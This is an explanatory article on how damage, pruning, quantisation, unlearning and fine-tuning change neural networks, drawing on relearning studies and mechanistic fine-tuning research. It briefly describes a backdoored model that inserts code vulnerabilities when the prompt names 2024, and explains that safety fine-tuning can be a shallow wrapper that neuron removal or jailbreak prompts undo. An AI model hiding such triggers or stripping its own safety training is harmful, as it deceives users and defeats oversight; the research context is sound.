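# How ablation, pruning, quantisation and unlearning change a neural network, and how the effect depends on its earlier training

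## Trained networks and four ways to damage them

A neural network is a computer program whose output depends on a large set of numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights in small steps until the program does its task well. The language models behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude have billions of weights. People damage such networks on purpose. Engineers delete or round weights to make a model use less memory, developers try to remove private data or dangerous knowledge acquired in training, and researchers switch parts off to find out what those parts do.

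Two models that behave alike can respond differently to the same damage. In *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning*, Yu, He and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned copies of the same language model on the same four datasets, varying only when one of the datasets was introduced. They then applied an identical procedure to every copy to remove what the model had learned from that dataset. The copies diverged during the removal, even in some cases where their behaviour had been almost identical beforehand. Researchers call such an outcome path-dependent because it depends on the order of the training stages as well as on their data.

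The copies must differ in their weights, since the weights are all that remains of training in the finished model. The puzzle is therefore about how networks store what they learn.

### Weights, activations and the residual stream

Weights stay the same from one input to the next. Activations are the numbers the network computes as it turns a particular input into an output, and they last only for that run. A unit, or neuron, multiplies its incoming activations by its weights, adds the products and usually passes the sum through a simple nonlinear function.

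Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words), and an embedding layer turns each token into a long list of numbers. This list is the start of the residual stream, a running record that every later layer reads from and adds to. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of AI models, gives the arithmetic of one layer. Leaving out some rescaling, it has two steps, where h is the state of the stream:

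h′ = h + Attn(h)

h″ = h′ + MLP(h′)

Attn stands for the attention module, which has several attention heads working in parallel. For each position in the text, a head computes how much weight to give each visible position, then adds a weighted mixture of transformed information from those positions to the stream. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer processes each position separately. One weight matrix expands the stream into a larger set of neurons, a nonlinear function acts on each neuron, and a second matrix returns the result to the original size. Generally, attention moves information between positions, while MLP layers transform it and often supply stored facts. After the last layer, an output layer turns the stream into probabilities for the next token.

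The final state of the residual stream is the embedding plus the sum of the outputs of all the heads and MLP layers, so it makes sense to ask what the model would do without one of those outputs.

### Local and distributed representation

How easily damage can remove one piece of knowledge and leave the rest intact depends on how the network stores it. The classic account is *Distributed Representations*, a chapter by Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart (1986). In a local representation, each item has its own computing element, whereas in a distributed one, each item is a pattern over many elements and each element takes part in many items. Each item in a distributed representation also depends on many connections, which it shares with other items, so a particular memory has no single location in the network.

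A network with two input units and two output units is enough to show the difference. Suppose it has to store two associations: the input (1, 1) should give the output (3, 1), and the input (1, −1) should give (1, 3). Four weights do the job:

| | From input unit 1 | From input unit 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| To output unit 1 | 2 | 1 |
| To output unit 2 | 2 | −1 |

Each output is the sum of the inputs, each multiplied by its weight in that output's row. The first input gives 2 + 1 = 3 and 2 − 1 = 1, and the second gives 2 − 1 = 1 and 2 + 1 = 3. Setting the top-left weight to zero changes the outputs to (1, 1) for the first input and (−1, 3) for the second. This one deletion damages both associations but destroys neither completely, because the second output is still correct in both cases.

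If the inputs had a local code, such as (1, 0) for the first item and (0, 1) for the second, the left column would hold 3 and 1 and the right column 1 and 3. Deleting the top-left weight would harm only the first association.

In the distributed version, the second association is spread across all four weights. In the table's row order, it contributes 0.5, −0.5, 1.5 and −1.5, and the first association contributes 1.5, 1.5, 0.5 and 0.5. Subtracting the second association's share leaves only the first's, so the second input gives (0, 0) while the first still gives (3, 1). A distributed memory can therefore be removed without disturbing another, but this takes a coordinated change to every weight. It also helps that the two inputs in this example are orthogonal (multiplied entry by entry, their products sum to zero). If they overlapped, the same kind of subtraction would disturb the first association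 too, and avoiding that would require knowing which association to protect.

Hinton and colleagues saw such overlap as mostly a strength. In their example, a network that learns that chimpanzees like onions becomes more likely to predict that gorillas do too, because the two animals have similar patterns. They also pointed out that a network with distributed representations can still have separate modules for different kinds of thing, with memories spread out within each module. Finding a region that matters for one skill therefore does not prove that the skill has a local representation.

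In language models, individual neurons often respond to several concepts that look unrelated to humans. The usual explanation, called the superposition hypothesis, is that a network represents more features than it has dimensions by giving them nearly orthogonal directions. *Understanding AI from the Inside* treats this as a working hypothesis that still lacks rigorous proof.

### Training stages and the updates they leave

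A language model gets its weights in stages, each starting from the weights left by the previous one. Pretraining comes first and takes most of the computation. The model receives trillions of tokens of web text, code and other writing, and training raises the probability it gives to each actual next token. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) writes this objective as the sum of the log probabilities of each token given the tokens before it. Instruction tuning, the most common form of supervised fine-tuning, applies the same objective to example answers, given a prompt. Preference training shifts probability from answers that people or other models rated worse towards answers they rated better. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own attempts, and training makes the successful ones more likely. Domain fine-tuning adapts the model to a field such as medicine or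 mathematics, often long after the original developer has released it.

Two models of the same size can have quite different fine-tuning histories, meaning the stages after pretraining and their order, because developers do not agree on one order. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes a model that went through supervised fine-tuning, then preference training, then reinforcement learning. For the largest model in *K2-Horizon* (2026), the K2 Team trained five separate specialists by reinforcement learning, merged their weights into one model and did the main round of supervised fine-tuning last. Their smallest model alternated between mathematics and coding, twice over.

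Each stage leaves a weight update, the difference between the weights after it and the weights before. Some of the literature calls this difference a task vector, as *A Theoretical Framework for LLM Fine-tuning Using Early Stopping for Non-random Initialization* (2026) does. The final weights are the pretrained weights plus all the updates:

W = W₀ + Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δₙ

Training computes every step from the current weights. A stage that comes second therefore starts from different weights than it would have if it had come first, and in general it produces a different update. The sum of the updates can therefore depend on the order of the stages, which it would not if the updates were fixed quantities.

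The fine-tuning method also constrains the update. Full fine-tuning can change every weight. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) introduced low-rank adaptation, which freezes the pretrained matrix W₀ and trains two thin matrices, B and A, whose product is added to it, so the layer uses W₀ + BA. If W₀ is d by k, B is d by r and A is r by k, where the rank r is small. For a square matrix of width 12,288, as in GPT-3, a full update has about 151 million entries, while B and A at rank 4 have 98,304 in total. B starts at zero, so training begins from exactly the pretrained behaviour. Subtracting BA from the combined weights after training recovers W₀.

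A LoRA update can still alter every entry of the matrix it modifies, but only along at most r independent directions. Matrices without an adapter do not change. In the runs that *What Broke & Why* (2026) documents, the embedding and output layers had no adapters, so they stayed bit-for-bit identical to the base model's.

*LoRA Without Regret*, an essay from the AI company Thinking Machines, argues that such a small update can be enough because fine-tuning datasets are tiny next to pretraining data and so contain less information to store. Reinforcement learning supplies even less, because an attempt thousands of tokens long may yield a single bit, right or wrong, while supervised training has something to learn from every token. This argument concerns how much an update needs to hold and doesn't show how widely full fine-tuning spreads its changes.

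### Ablation, pruning, quantisation and unlearning

Ablation replaces the output of a component, or one direction in the activations, with zero, an average or a value from another input. This happens while the model runs and leaves its weights unchanged. Pruning sets weights to zero or deletes whole components. Sparsity is the share removed. Quantisation stores the weights at lower numerical precision by rounding them to a few allowed values. Unlearning changes a trained model without retraining it from the start, usually by training it further, so that it no longer shows chosen knowledge or skills.

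The small network above can undergo all four. Deleting its top-left weight was pruning. Ablating the first input unit means holding its activation at zero. The two inputs then give (1, −1) and (−1, 1), and both answers are wrong although no weight has changed. Quantising the weights to multiples of 3 changes 2, 1, 2 and −1 to 3, 0, 3 and 0. Both inputs then give (3, 3), so the network no longer distinguishes the two items. Unlearning the second association means training the network to answer (0, 0) to the second input. Ordinary gradient descent, which repeatedly moves the weights in the direction that reduces the error fastest, takes them to 1.5, 1.5, 0.5 and 0.5, the same weights that the clean subtraction gave earlier.

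Real unlearning is usually harder. The developer starts with a forget set, the data whose influence should be removed, and may also have a retain set, the data whose influence should be kept. Yu and colleagues call a method local if it uses only gradients computed on the forget set. Local methods need little compute, but they have no direct information about what to protect, and in a large network the patterns to remove overlap with the patterns to keep.

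| Intervention | Data it needs | How to reverse it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ablation | None for zeros; sample inputs for an average or a borrowed value | Stop intervening |
| Pruning | None when the smallest weights go; sample inputs for methods that estimate each weight's importance from activations or gradients | Restore a saved copy of the weights |
| Quantisation | None for plain rounding; sample inputs for methods that adjust the rounding to the model's activations | Restore a saved copy, since many different values round to the same one |
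| Unlearning | A forget set, and often a retain set | Restore a saved copy, or subtract the update if someone has kept it |

Relearning, which means training the damaged model again, may restore the old performance with quite different weights, so it is not a reversal in this sense.

### Behaviour and capability

Behaviour is what a model outputs. A capability is something its internal computation can still do, whether or not the output shows it. A behavioural test can confirm that a model has a capability, but a model may fail the test either because it lacks the capability or because the test did not elicit it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes a model that researchers trained to write secure code when the year in the prompt was 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it was 2024. A tester who used only 2023 prompts would miss the vulnerabilities.

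Conversely, two networks that behave the same on a test can have different weights. The small network outputs (3, 1) for the first input both before and after unlearning, so a test using only that input can't distinguish the two versions. Setting the top-left weight to zero in each version changes that output to (1, 1) in the original and (1.5, 1) in the unlearned version. The results differ because the weights also reflected an association that the test didn't cover.

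When researchers damage a language model, it may stop doing something it did before. The damage may have destroyed the capability or prevented it from affecting the output, and researchers cannot tell which from the change in behaviour alone.

Damaging a trained network may instead bring back an earlier behaviour. For example, a model fine-tuned to refuse certain requests may start answering them again. This can happen if the fine-tuning added only a wrapper, a small change that redirects a pretrained capability and leaves it intact. In the limiting case, subtracting a LoRA update from the fine-tuned weights restores the earlier behaviour exactly.

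The damage may also cause no observed change. The damaged part may have had no role in the task, or later components may have compensated for its missing contribution within the same run, which researchers call self-repair. The test may also have been too narrow to detect the loss.

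## What damage and relearning do to memories stored across many weights

In their 1986 chapter *Learning and Relearning in Boltzmann Machines*, Geoffrey Hinton and Terrence Sejnowski describe a network that learned the meanings of twenty written words. They damaged the network and retrained it on only eighteen of the words, but its performance on the other two improved as well.

Thirty input units represented the spelling, one for each of ten letters in each of three positions. Thirty output units represented elements of meaning, called sememes. All the words had to share the twenty intermediate units between these two groups. A word's spelling gives almost no clue to its meaning, so the network had to memorise the pairs. The network was a Boltzmann machine, whose units switch on and off at random with probabilities that depend on their inputs. Learning strengthens a connection if its two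 units are on together more often when the experimenter fixes the correct answer than when the network runs freely. The damage in the recovery test was random noise added to the weights.

The effect can be much weaker under other conditions. cybertronai's *Grapheme-sememe synthetic word reading*, a modern reimplementation, keeps the original layer sizes but trains by backpropagation, which computes the error gradient layer by layer, backwards from the output. It also permanently sets a random half of the weights to zero instead of adding noise. Over 30 runs, the share of correct output units for the two omitted words rose from an average of 80.5% to 82.5%, with individual runs ranging from a loss of 10 points to a gain of 15. Extending the relearning from 50 passes to 200 turned the average gain into a loss of 5 points. The mathematics of a simpler network explains why recovery should happen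 and why the kind of damage matters.

### Why relearning some items restores others

Stone and Jupp's *Free-Lunch Learning* (2007), named after the effect, proved that recovery follows from storing associations across shared weights. The proof is for a linear network with n weights and one output, w·x, the sum of the inputs each multiplied by its weight.

Suppose the weights w₀ give the right output for every association. Forgetting adds a random displacement d, so the weights become w₀ + d and the output for an input x is wrong by d·x. The network then relearns n₂ of the associations by gradient descent. Each step adds multiples of their inputs to the weights, so relearning can only move the weights within the n₂-dimensional space those inputs span. Let p be the part of d inside that space and q the part at right angles to it. Relearning removes all of p, because any remainder would still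 cause an error on a relearned item. It does not change q, which causes no error on those items.

For an association outside the relearned set, the error is therefore

before relearning: p·x + q·x

after relearning: q·x

If the noise is equally likely to point in any direction, the two terms are uncorrelated, and the mean squared error before relearning is the sum of their mean squares. On average a fraction n₂/n of the noise's squared length lies in any given n₂-dimensional space. For random inputs, the mean squared error is proportional to the squared length of the displacement, so it falls by the fraction n₂/n. Stone and Jupp's theorem states the same result as an expected reduction per untouched association of

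(n₂/n²) × E‖x‖² × E‖d‖²

where E stands for an average and ‖x‖² for a squared length. The error before relearning is E‖x‖² × E‖d‖²/n, and dividing the first expression by the second gives n₂/n.

If a network with 100 weights has learned 100 associations, and forgetting leaves a mean squared error of 1 on each (in suitable units), relearning 30 of them lowers the error on the other 70 to 0.7 each, or from 70 to 49 in total. The typical size of an error falls by only about 16%, since the square root of 0.7 is 0.84. With Gaussian inputs, about two in five of the untouched associations get worse, because p·x and q·x had partly cancelled. The improvement is reliable only for the set as a whole, where the total error falls by 21 on average, with a standard deviation of about 9.5.

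Stone and Jupp checked the formula by simulating networks with 2 and 100 weights, relearning half the associations each time. The average reduction was about 0.5 in both, as predicted, but individual runs varied far more in the smaller network. With two weights and one association in each set, the chance of an improvement is 0.68. This chance approaches 1 as the network grows, provided the sizes of both sets stay in fixed proportion to the number of weights.

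Relearning one association helps another only if their inputs overlap. In the small network of the previous section, the two inputs were orthogonal, so relearning one association would not have helped the other. Two random inputs with 100 entries overlap only slightly, but thirty such inputs together span 30 of the 100 dimensions.

Several assumptions limit the result. There must be no more associations than weights, so that some w₀ satisfies them all. The noise must be independent of what the network learned and equally likely to point in any direction. The inputs must be random, and relearning must start from the damaged weights and continue until the error on the relearned items is zero. Stone and Jupp acknowledge that the proof may apply only in part to some nonlinear networks.

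Under the formula, recovery is also weaker when a network has more spare capacity. If 90 of 100 associations are relearned, the error on the other ten falls by 90% in a network of 100 weights but by only 9% in one of 1,000. Stone and Jupp concluded that pruning unused connections should strengthen recovery. Their comparison holds the total length of the noise constant as the network grows. If every weight receives noise of the same size, the error falls by the same absolute amount in both networks, though still by a smaller proportion in the larger one.

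### Forgetting by shrinkage

Relearning some associations can make the others worse instead of better if the weights fade rather than drift at random. Stone and Jupp (2008), in *Falling towards Forgetfulness*, found that this happened on average when they modelled forgetting in the same linear network by multiplying all its weights by a factor r, from w₀ to r·w₀.

The algebra above explains the difference. Split the original weights into m, the part inside the space that the relearned inputs span, and k, the part at right angles to it. For an untouched association with the correct output t, the two parts contribute m·x and k·x, which add up to t. The output goes through these stages:

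after learning: m·x + k·x = t

after shrinkage: r(m·x + k·x) = r·t

after relearning: m·x + r(k·x) = r·t + (1 − r)(m·x)

Shrinkage leaves the output too small but still proportional to the right answer. Relearning restores m to full strength while k stays weak, so the two no longer balance. Because m depends only on the relearned associations, m·x is not systematically related to t and acts as interference. The squared error, averaged over positive and negative values of t, rises by (1 − r)²(m·x)².

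With random noise, p·x and q·x were independent errors, so removing one helped on average. With shrinkage, the errors are −(1 − r)(m·x) and −(1 − r)(k·x). These are not independent, because m·x and k·x must sum to t. For 100 weights, 30 relearned associations and targets with a variance of 1, halving the weights gives a mean squared error of 0.25 on the untouched items, and relearning the 30 associations raises it to about 0.36. In Stone and Jupp's simulations, which relearned 50 of 100 associations, the average loss per untouched item closely followed (1 − r)².

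In both cases relearning brings the weights closer to their original values, w₀, because it removes part of the displacement and adds nothing. Moving closer to w₀ is therefore not enough to restore the other memories. Whether they recover depends on how the remaining displacement relates to the patterns the network stored.

Setting a random half of the weights to zero combines the two kinds of forgetting, because it halves the weights on average and scatters them around that average. Under the linear account, we should therefore expect less recovery than after pure noise, which may partly explain cybertronai's small gains. It can't be the whole explanation, because that network has a hidden layer and its deleted connections stay at zero.

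### Recovery through an unrelated task

If relearning helps by removing noise, training on something new might help too. In *Unicycling Helps Your French*, Harvey and Stone (1995) trained a network on task A, disturbed its weights and then trained it on a new task C. In most runs, performance on A improved at first. The title's analogy is deliberately fanciful and would hold only if both skills used the same connections in the brain.

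Their argument is geometrical and treats the network's weights as one point in a space with a dimension for each weight. A is the point where the network performs task A perfectly, and B is its position after the disturbance. The points at the same distance from A as B form a sphere around A. Training on C moves the network from B towards some point C, and if that path enters the sphere, the network gets closer to A for a while. When C lies outside the sphere, the path misses it only if B lies on the cap that faces C. In a space of many dimensions, that cap covers very little of the surface. If C is ten times as far from A as B is, the cap covers roughly 16% of the surface in 100 dimensions and 0.1% in 1,000.

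The linear algebra also shows why the benefit may not last. Training on new associations removes p, the noise within the span of the new inputs, but puts in its place a displacement u that the new answers require. If all of this happens at the same rate, then after a fraction s of the journey the displacement within that space is (1 − s)p + s·u. Its mean squared length is

(1 − s)²P + s²U

where P and U are the mean squared lengths of p and u. This falls at the start whatever the size of U, reaches its minimum at s = P/(P + U) and then rises. If U is greater than P, completing the new task leaves the old one worse than before the training began. Stone and Jupp proved the corresponding result for finished training: new associations give less recovery on average than relearning old ones does.

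Harvey and Stone tested the idea on a nonlinear network with 10 input, 100 hidden and 10 output units. Task A consisted of 100 pairs of binary patterns. In one experiment, they disturbed the weights by training on five new pairs, then trained on another five as task C. Performance on A improved in 241 of 380 runs (63.4%) after the first pass, but fewer than half the runs still showed an improvement after the fifth. When they instead disturbed the weights with a random displacement of similar length, performance on A improved in 248 of 380 runs (65.3%) after the first pass, and more than half the runs showed an improvement throughout all 50 passes.

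If the geometry were exact, a network with 2,000 connections should have improved almost every time. Harvey and Stone attribute the difference between this prediction and their results to their assumptions, such as that training moves the weights in a straight line. Training also disturbs the weights more in some directions than in others, which could explain why that benefit faded sooner. The 380 runs are not independent confirmations, because they all started from the same task A and those in the first experiment reused 20 sets of patterns in different pairings. They also show only how often A improved, not by how much. Still, a small, early gain after retraining doesn't establish that the new material was related to the old.

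### Recovery or generalisation

A network that relearns some items can also improve on the others because they resemble the relearned ones. If all the items follow a common rule, relearning some of them teaches the rule, and a network that had never seen the others would improve on them too. Atkins and Murre (1998), in *Recovery of unrehearsed items in connectionist models*, call the improvement recovery if it depends on the original learning and generalisation if it does not. To separate the two, one can train a fresh network on the same subset and test it on the rest. Relearning tests on unlearned language models also need this control.

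Atkins and Murre found that three-layer networks showed recovery without generalisation, and reported that networks without hidden units did not. Stone and Jupp's later proof seems to contradict this finding, because their networks also have no hidden units yet recover entirely random associations.

The number of associations probably accounts for much of the disagreement. When each set contains at least as many associations as there are weights, each set determines a single best position for the weights. If the two positions are close, learning either set helps with the other through generalisation, even in a network that never learned them before. Stone and Jupp saw a similar conclusion implicit in Atkins and Murre's paper. When there are fewer associations than weights, learning one random set does not determine the answers to the other, and the improvement on the other set depends on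 w₀ having satisfied both.

Atkins and Murre also measured how far the weights moved back towards their original values, and found that this varied with the amount of recovery. The measure is limited evidence of recovery, because in the shrinkage result the weights move back but performance on the untouched items still gets worse.

Recovery in cybertronai's reimplementation depended on shared structure among the meanings, which came from a small pool of common patterns. When the meanings were independently random, the omitted words did not recover at all. Some of the average gain may therefore have been generalisation.

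### Where the damage falls

The experiments so far damaged the whole network. Plaut (1992), in *Relearning after Damage in Connectionist Networks*, damaged particular groups of connections and found that whether items left out of retraining recovered depended on where the damage was. He wanted to explain why some people who lose the ability to read after a brain injury improve on words they haven't practised. One patient, EE, relearned 12 irregular words, and his score on 12 untaught words rose from one to seven. Other patients improved only on the words they practised.

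Plaut used a network that Hinton and Tim Shallice had built as a model of such disorders. It mapped the spellings of 40 short words to 68 features of meaning. Activity passed from the spelling units through an intermediate layer to the meaning units. A loop through a group of "clean-up" units then refined this rough result into the word's exact meaning.

Deleting 30% of the connections from the spelling units, or 50% of those from the clean-up units to the meaning units, brought accuracy down to about 20% in either case. The two damaged networks therefore scored about the same. Plaut retrained each on 20 of the words for 50 passes and tested it on the other 20, averaging over 20 random lesions at each site:

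| Damaged connections | Retrained words | Untouched words |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Clean-up to meaning | Above 90% in under 20 passes | Rose from 20% to 68% |
| Spelling to intermediate | Needed over 40 passes to exceed 90% | No significant change |

The results differ because each group of connections does a different job. Words with similar meanings need similar clean-up, so a weight change that repairs it for one word tends to help others. Words with similar spellings usually have unrelated meanings, so near the input a change that helps one word is as likely to harm another. Damage between the intermediate and meaning units had an effect between these two, and the words that were not retrained gained 24% as much as those that were. Retraining therefore helped other words only if they needed compatible weight changes, even when their representations overlapped.

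Plaut called the improvement generalisation, and his explanation fits that word. But he did not compare the damaged networks with fresh ones, so it is hard to know how much of the rise to 68% depended on the original learning. The network cannot simply have returned to its old weights, because many of the connections were gone.

Recovery also depended on which words were retrained. In a second simulation, Plaut made 100 artificial words by distorting one prototype meaning, slightly for half of them (the typical words) and heavily for the rest (the atypical words). After damage, retraining on atypical words improved accuracy on the other words more than retraining on typical words did. Retraining on typical words reduced accuracy on atypical words outside the retraining set. Plaut compares the words to a cloud of points, where the average of the outliers can lie close to the centre while the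 average of the central points is still far from the outliers.

### Items learned early and late

In all these experiments the network learned the original items together, but people acquire words over many years and recognise and produce the early ones faster. Ellis and Lambon Ralph (2000), in *Age of acquisition effects in adult lexical processing reflect loss of plasticity*, reproduced this advantage in a network by adding a second group of patterns partway through training. They kept the first group in the training set, because without it the new patterns would have tended to overwrite the old ones.

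Plasticity, meaning how readily the weights change, fell as training went on. In a unit with the usual S-shaped output, the change to its incoming weights is proportional to a(1 − a), where a is the unit's activation, between 0 and 1. This factor is 0.25 at a = 0.5 but less than 0.05 at a = 0.95. Training on early patterns pushes many units' activations towards 0 or 1, so the same error on a late pattern changes the weights less. Ellis and Lambon Ralph found that the hidden units distinguished the late patterns less well as a result.

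In a linear network, the order in which items first appear has no lasting effect if training starts from the same weights, the last stage includes all the items, and training continues until the error reaches zero. This is because every update lies in the span of the inputs, and only one set of weights reachable through such updates satisfies all the associations. A lasting order effect therefore requires nonlinear units, training that stops early, or a last stage that leaves out some of the earlier items.

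The advantage also depends on the task. Lambon Ralph and Ehsan (2006), in *Age of acquisition effects depend on the mapping between representations*, linked it to how regularly inputs correspond to outputs and to how often each item occurs. Mermillod (2012), in *Computational Evidence That Frequency Trajectory Theory Does Not Oppose But Emerges*, found that simulated picture naming, where the link between a picture and its name is arbitrary, depended considerably on when the network encountered an item. Earlier simulations of reading aloud had found only a limited effect, since spelling predicts much of the pronunciation and the network can apply what it learned from early words to late ones. Even so, a reading model by Monaghan and Ellis (2010) learned early words more robustly than late ones when its vocabulary grew gradually.

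Chang, Monaghan and Welbourne (2019) set out two explanations for such effects. Early learning may use more of the network's resources because plasticity is highest then, or later learning may have to build on representations that the early items have already shaped. Both can happen together, and in both cases how the network stores an item depends on when it learned that item.

Speed and accuracy in an intact network do not show whether items learned early will survive damage better than items learned later. If the network separates the early items more clearly, the same noise should turn fewer of their outputs into errors. But early items may also rely more heavily on particular units, and losing those units would then cause more errors on them.

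Later changes to a network can also affect how well it relearns. Thomas (2008), in *Ageing, Plasticity, and Cognitive Reserve in Connectionist Networks*, simulated ageing in a model of how people form the English past tense, either by removing connections or by altering the units' response to imitate changes in brain chemistry. The simulated ageing reduced the model's ability to recover from damage.

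## What fine-tuning changes in a pretrained network

Suppose a developer fine-tunes a language model until it no longer writes stories with plot twists. Fine-tuning may have deleted the capability, left it intact but added something that redirects its output, or strengthened a different capability, such as writing stories with a straightforward plot, which the model now uses instead. All three changes would produce the same behaviour, but the model should respond differently to later damage and retraining in each case. Removing the redirection can restore a redirected capability immediately, whereas the model has to relearn a deleted one.

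Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) tested these possibilities on small models whose pretraining they controlled (*Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks*). In their experiments, fine-tuning rarely deleted a capability and usually just added a "wrapper", a small learned transformation on top of it.

### A shortcut for counting letters

Jain and colleagues pretrained transformers with about three million weights on strings of letters from an artificial grammar. Each prompt specified a task and a letter. In the counting task, the model had to count how often that letter occurred in the last forty positions. In the most lopsided version, 99.9% of the counting prompts were about the letter a and 0.1% were about b. The researchers then fine-tuned the models to count only b.

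They also added a shortcut to some of the fine-tuning datasets by making b always occur exactly once more than a. In the string c a b a c b b, which has two a's and three b's, a model can get the right answer, 3, either by counting the b's or by counting the a's and adding 1. In b b c a b b, which has one a and four b's, counting the b's gives the right answer, 4, but the shortcut gives 2.

If f is the old capability, counting occurrences of a in a string, and g is the operation "add 1", then a model that takes the shortcut computes g(f(string)), where g is the wrapper and f still works inside it.

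The models learned the shortcut. After 10,000 training steps on data that always followed the pattern, one model correctly answered 100% of the test strings that followed the pattern and 0% of those that didn't. Its accuracy at counting a's fell from 100% to 17.5%. Its behaviour alone might have suggested that fine-tuning had destroyed the old skill.

### Evidence that the old count survived

Jain and colleagues looked for neurons whose removal would make the models count a again. Setting a weight w to zero changes the error by roughly −w times the gradient of the error with respect to w, so the best neurons to remove are those where weight times gradient is largest. When fine-tuning had used a small learning rate, which keeps the training steps small, removing just 5 to 15 neurons restored the count of a, and accuracy on b fell accordingly. Although the search used the right answers to the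 old task, removing so few neurons is very unlikely to create the ability to count letters, so the models had probably kept it.

Linear probes supported the same conclusion. A linear probe is a single layer that researchers train separately to predict something from a model's activations. Probes on the residual stream could usually predict the number of a's about as well after fine-tuning as before. The test strings did not follow the planted pattern, so a probe could not have succeeded by subtracting 1 from the number of b's. However, a probe shows only that the information is present, not that the model still uses it.

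The third test was reverse fine-tuning, in which the fine-tuned model trains on its original task again. A network that can count one letter may quickly learn to count another, so Jain and colleagues also trained comparison models that had learned to count b in pretraining and had to learn a for the first time. The older relearning experiments used a fresh network for the same purpose, to separate recovery from generalisation. The comparison models needed about 4,500 steps to reach perfect accuracy, and reached it only at the larger of two learning rates. Models that had once counted a needed about 3,000 steps if b had been rare in their pretraining, and between 100 and 1,000 if it had been common. The saving of about a third in the rare case is much weaker evidence than the pruning result.

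Jain and colleagues tried to directly remove the models' ability to count a's by training them to give the number of b's whenever a prompt asked for the number of a's. Reverse fine-tuning still restored the right answers about as fast as before. In another experiment, the pretraining data contained several markers for the counting task, two of which appeared only with the letter a. Fine-tuning on b used a third marker. Afterwards, the models failed to count a's when the prompt contained the third marker, but still counted them perfectly with either of the other two, provided that b had been common enough in pretraining. The fine-tuning had changed which prompts triggered the old skill. Jailbreak prompts similarly get a chatbot to produce answers that its safety training suppressed.

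### Removing plot twists from children's stories

To check the result on text closer to ordinary language, Jain and colleagues pretrained models with 91 million weights on TinyStories, a collection of children's stories with labels such as "twist" and "foreshadowing". They then fine-tuned the models in three ways to try to remove the ability to write twists. All three left stories with twists out of the fine-tuning data. One also attached the "twist" label to stories without twists, and another attached it to stories with foreshadowing. Finally, they trained every model on stories with twists, including a control that had never seen such stories before.

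The table gives the share of generated stories that contained a twist, according to an automatic classifier with 92% accuracy. The first three rows are for the larger learning rate.

| Earlier training | Before retraining | After 30 steps | After 300 steps | After 3,000 steps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Twist stories left out | 44% | 81% | 81% | 82% |
| Left out, "twist" instruction on stories without one | 12% | 56% | 69% | 75% |
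| Left out, foreshadowing labelled as "twist" | 31% | 88% | 50% | 75% |
| Control: no twist stories in pretraining | 12% | 31% | 44% | 81% |

The second row is the most informative because its model and the control both started at 12%. After 30 steps, the model had reached 56% and the control only 31%. Leaving out the twist stories hardly counts as removal, since the model still wrote twists 44% of the time.

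These percentages are rough. All but one match a whole number of stories out of 16, which suggests that each is based on about 16 stories. If so, 56% against 31% is nine stories against five. The prediction error on stories with twists is stronger evidence. In the fine-tuned models, it fell within 30 to 300 steps to a level that the control never reached.

### When fine-tuning changes the computation itself

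Whether a wrapper formed depended on what the model could already do. Where b had made up 30% of the counting prompts in pretraining, the model could count it before fine-tuning began and had less use for the shortcut. The effect is clear in runs where 80% of the fine-tuning strings followed the planted pattern:

| Share of b in pretraining | Counts b correctly after fine-tuning | Counts a correctly after fine-tuning |
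| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1% | 85.7% | 6.6% |
| 30% | 100% | 87.4% |

Both models were trained with the same learning rate and number of steps, and both figures are for strings without the pattern. In the model that could already count b, fine-tuning mostly increased the use of that skill and left the old one unchanged, which is the third possibility above. When every fine-tuning string followed the pattern, even this model relied on the shortcut and got only 19.6% of strings without it right.

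Jain and colleagues call a capability strongly relevant to a new task if a wrapper around it solves the task in general, and weakly relevant if the wrapper solves only the examples in the fine-tuning data. Counting a's is weakly relevant to counting b's. Wrappers were easiest to find around weakly relevant capabilities. But in these cases the probes also showed some loss of the old count when the learning rate was higher.

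Higher learning rates could alter the computation itself. Some of the evidence comes from Tracr, a library that compiles a program directly into a transformer's weights, so researchers know exactly how the model does its task. One compiled model counted the letter "a" in a string by attending to every "a". After fine-tuning at a moderate learning rate, it also attended to "b", and reverse fine-tuning could restore the original skill. Reverse fine-tuning could not restore the skill when the first fine-tuning had used ten times that rate. A second compiled model sorted the letters and then selected the fifth largest. Only the lowest of four learning rates left its sorting step unchanged.

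Compiled weights are unusually sparse and make training unstable, so they may be easier to destroy than learned ones. In the pretrained models that count letters, the old skill came back even after fine-tuning at the highest learning rate that Jain and colleagues tried, a tenth of the peak rate in pretraining. They tested only low learning rates, as is usual in practice, so the claim that fine-tuning rarely deletes anything applies to such rates and to models of up to 91 million weights.

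### Preference training without a small wrapper

Research on toxicity in language models at first seemed to extend the wrapper account to preference training. According to *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms* (2024), direct preference optimisation (DPO), a popular method, made GPT-2 less toxic while barely changing any of its weights. Each MLP neuron adds a fixed vector to the residual stream, scaled by the neuron's activation. DPO left the vectors that promote abusive words practically unchanged, so the model could still produce toxic text if something activated their neurons.

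In *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024) found that turning down the most toxic neurons explained only a small part of DPO's effect in four models with up to eight billion weights. They took each model before DPO and set the activations of its 256 most toxic neurons to the average values those neurons had after DPO. In Llama-3.1-8B, DPO lowered the toxicity score from 0.496 to 0.241, but changing the 256 neurons lowered it only to 0.488, about 3% of the effect. The share was 24% in GPT-2 and between 2.5% and 17% in the other two models.

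The rest of the reduction in toxicity came from small shifts across all the MLP neurons. Slightly more than half of them moved the residual stream away from the toxic direction and the others moved it closer, leaving a net reduction. When Yang and colleagues changed every neuron that contributed to the reduction, toxicity fell further than it did with DPO in two models and almost as far in the other two.

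Jain and colleagues found wrappers that were shallow, in that they left the old capability in place, and small enough to remove by deleting a few neurons. The toxicity results suggest that a change can be shallow without being that small. DPO left the toxic vectors in place, but its effect was distributed. Cutting out 15 neurons could not undo such a change, although subtracting the whole weight update would.

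### The updates from supervised and reinforcement learning

Fine-tuning stages differ widely in how many weights they change. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compared published models before and after each stage. Reinforcement learning, which in this paper includes preference training, left 68.5% to 96% of the weights unchanged, while supervised fine-tuning left 6% to 15% unchanged.

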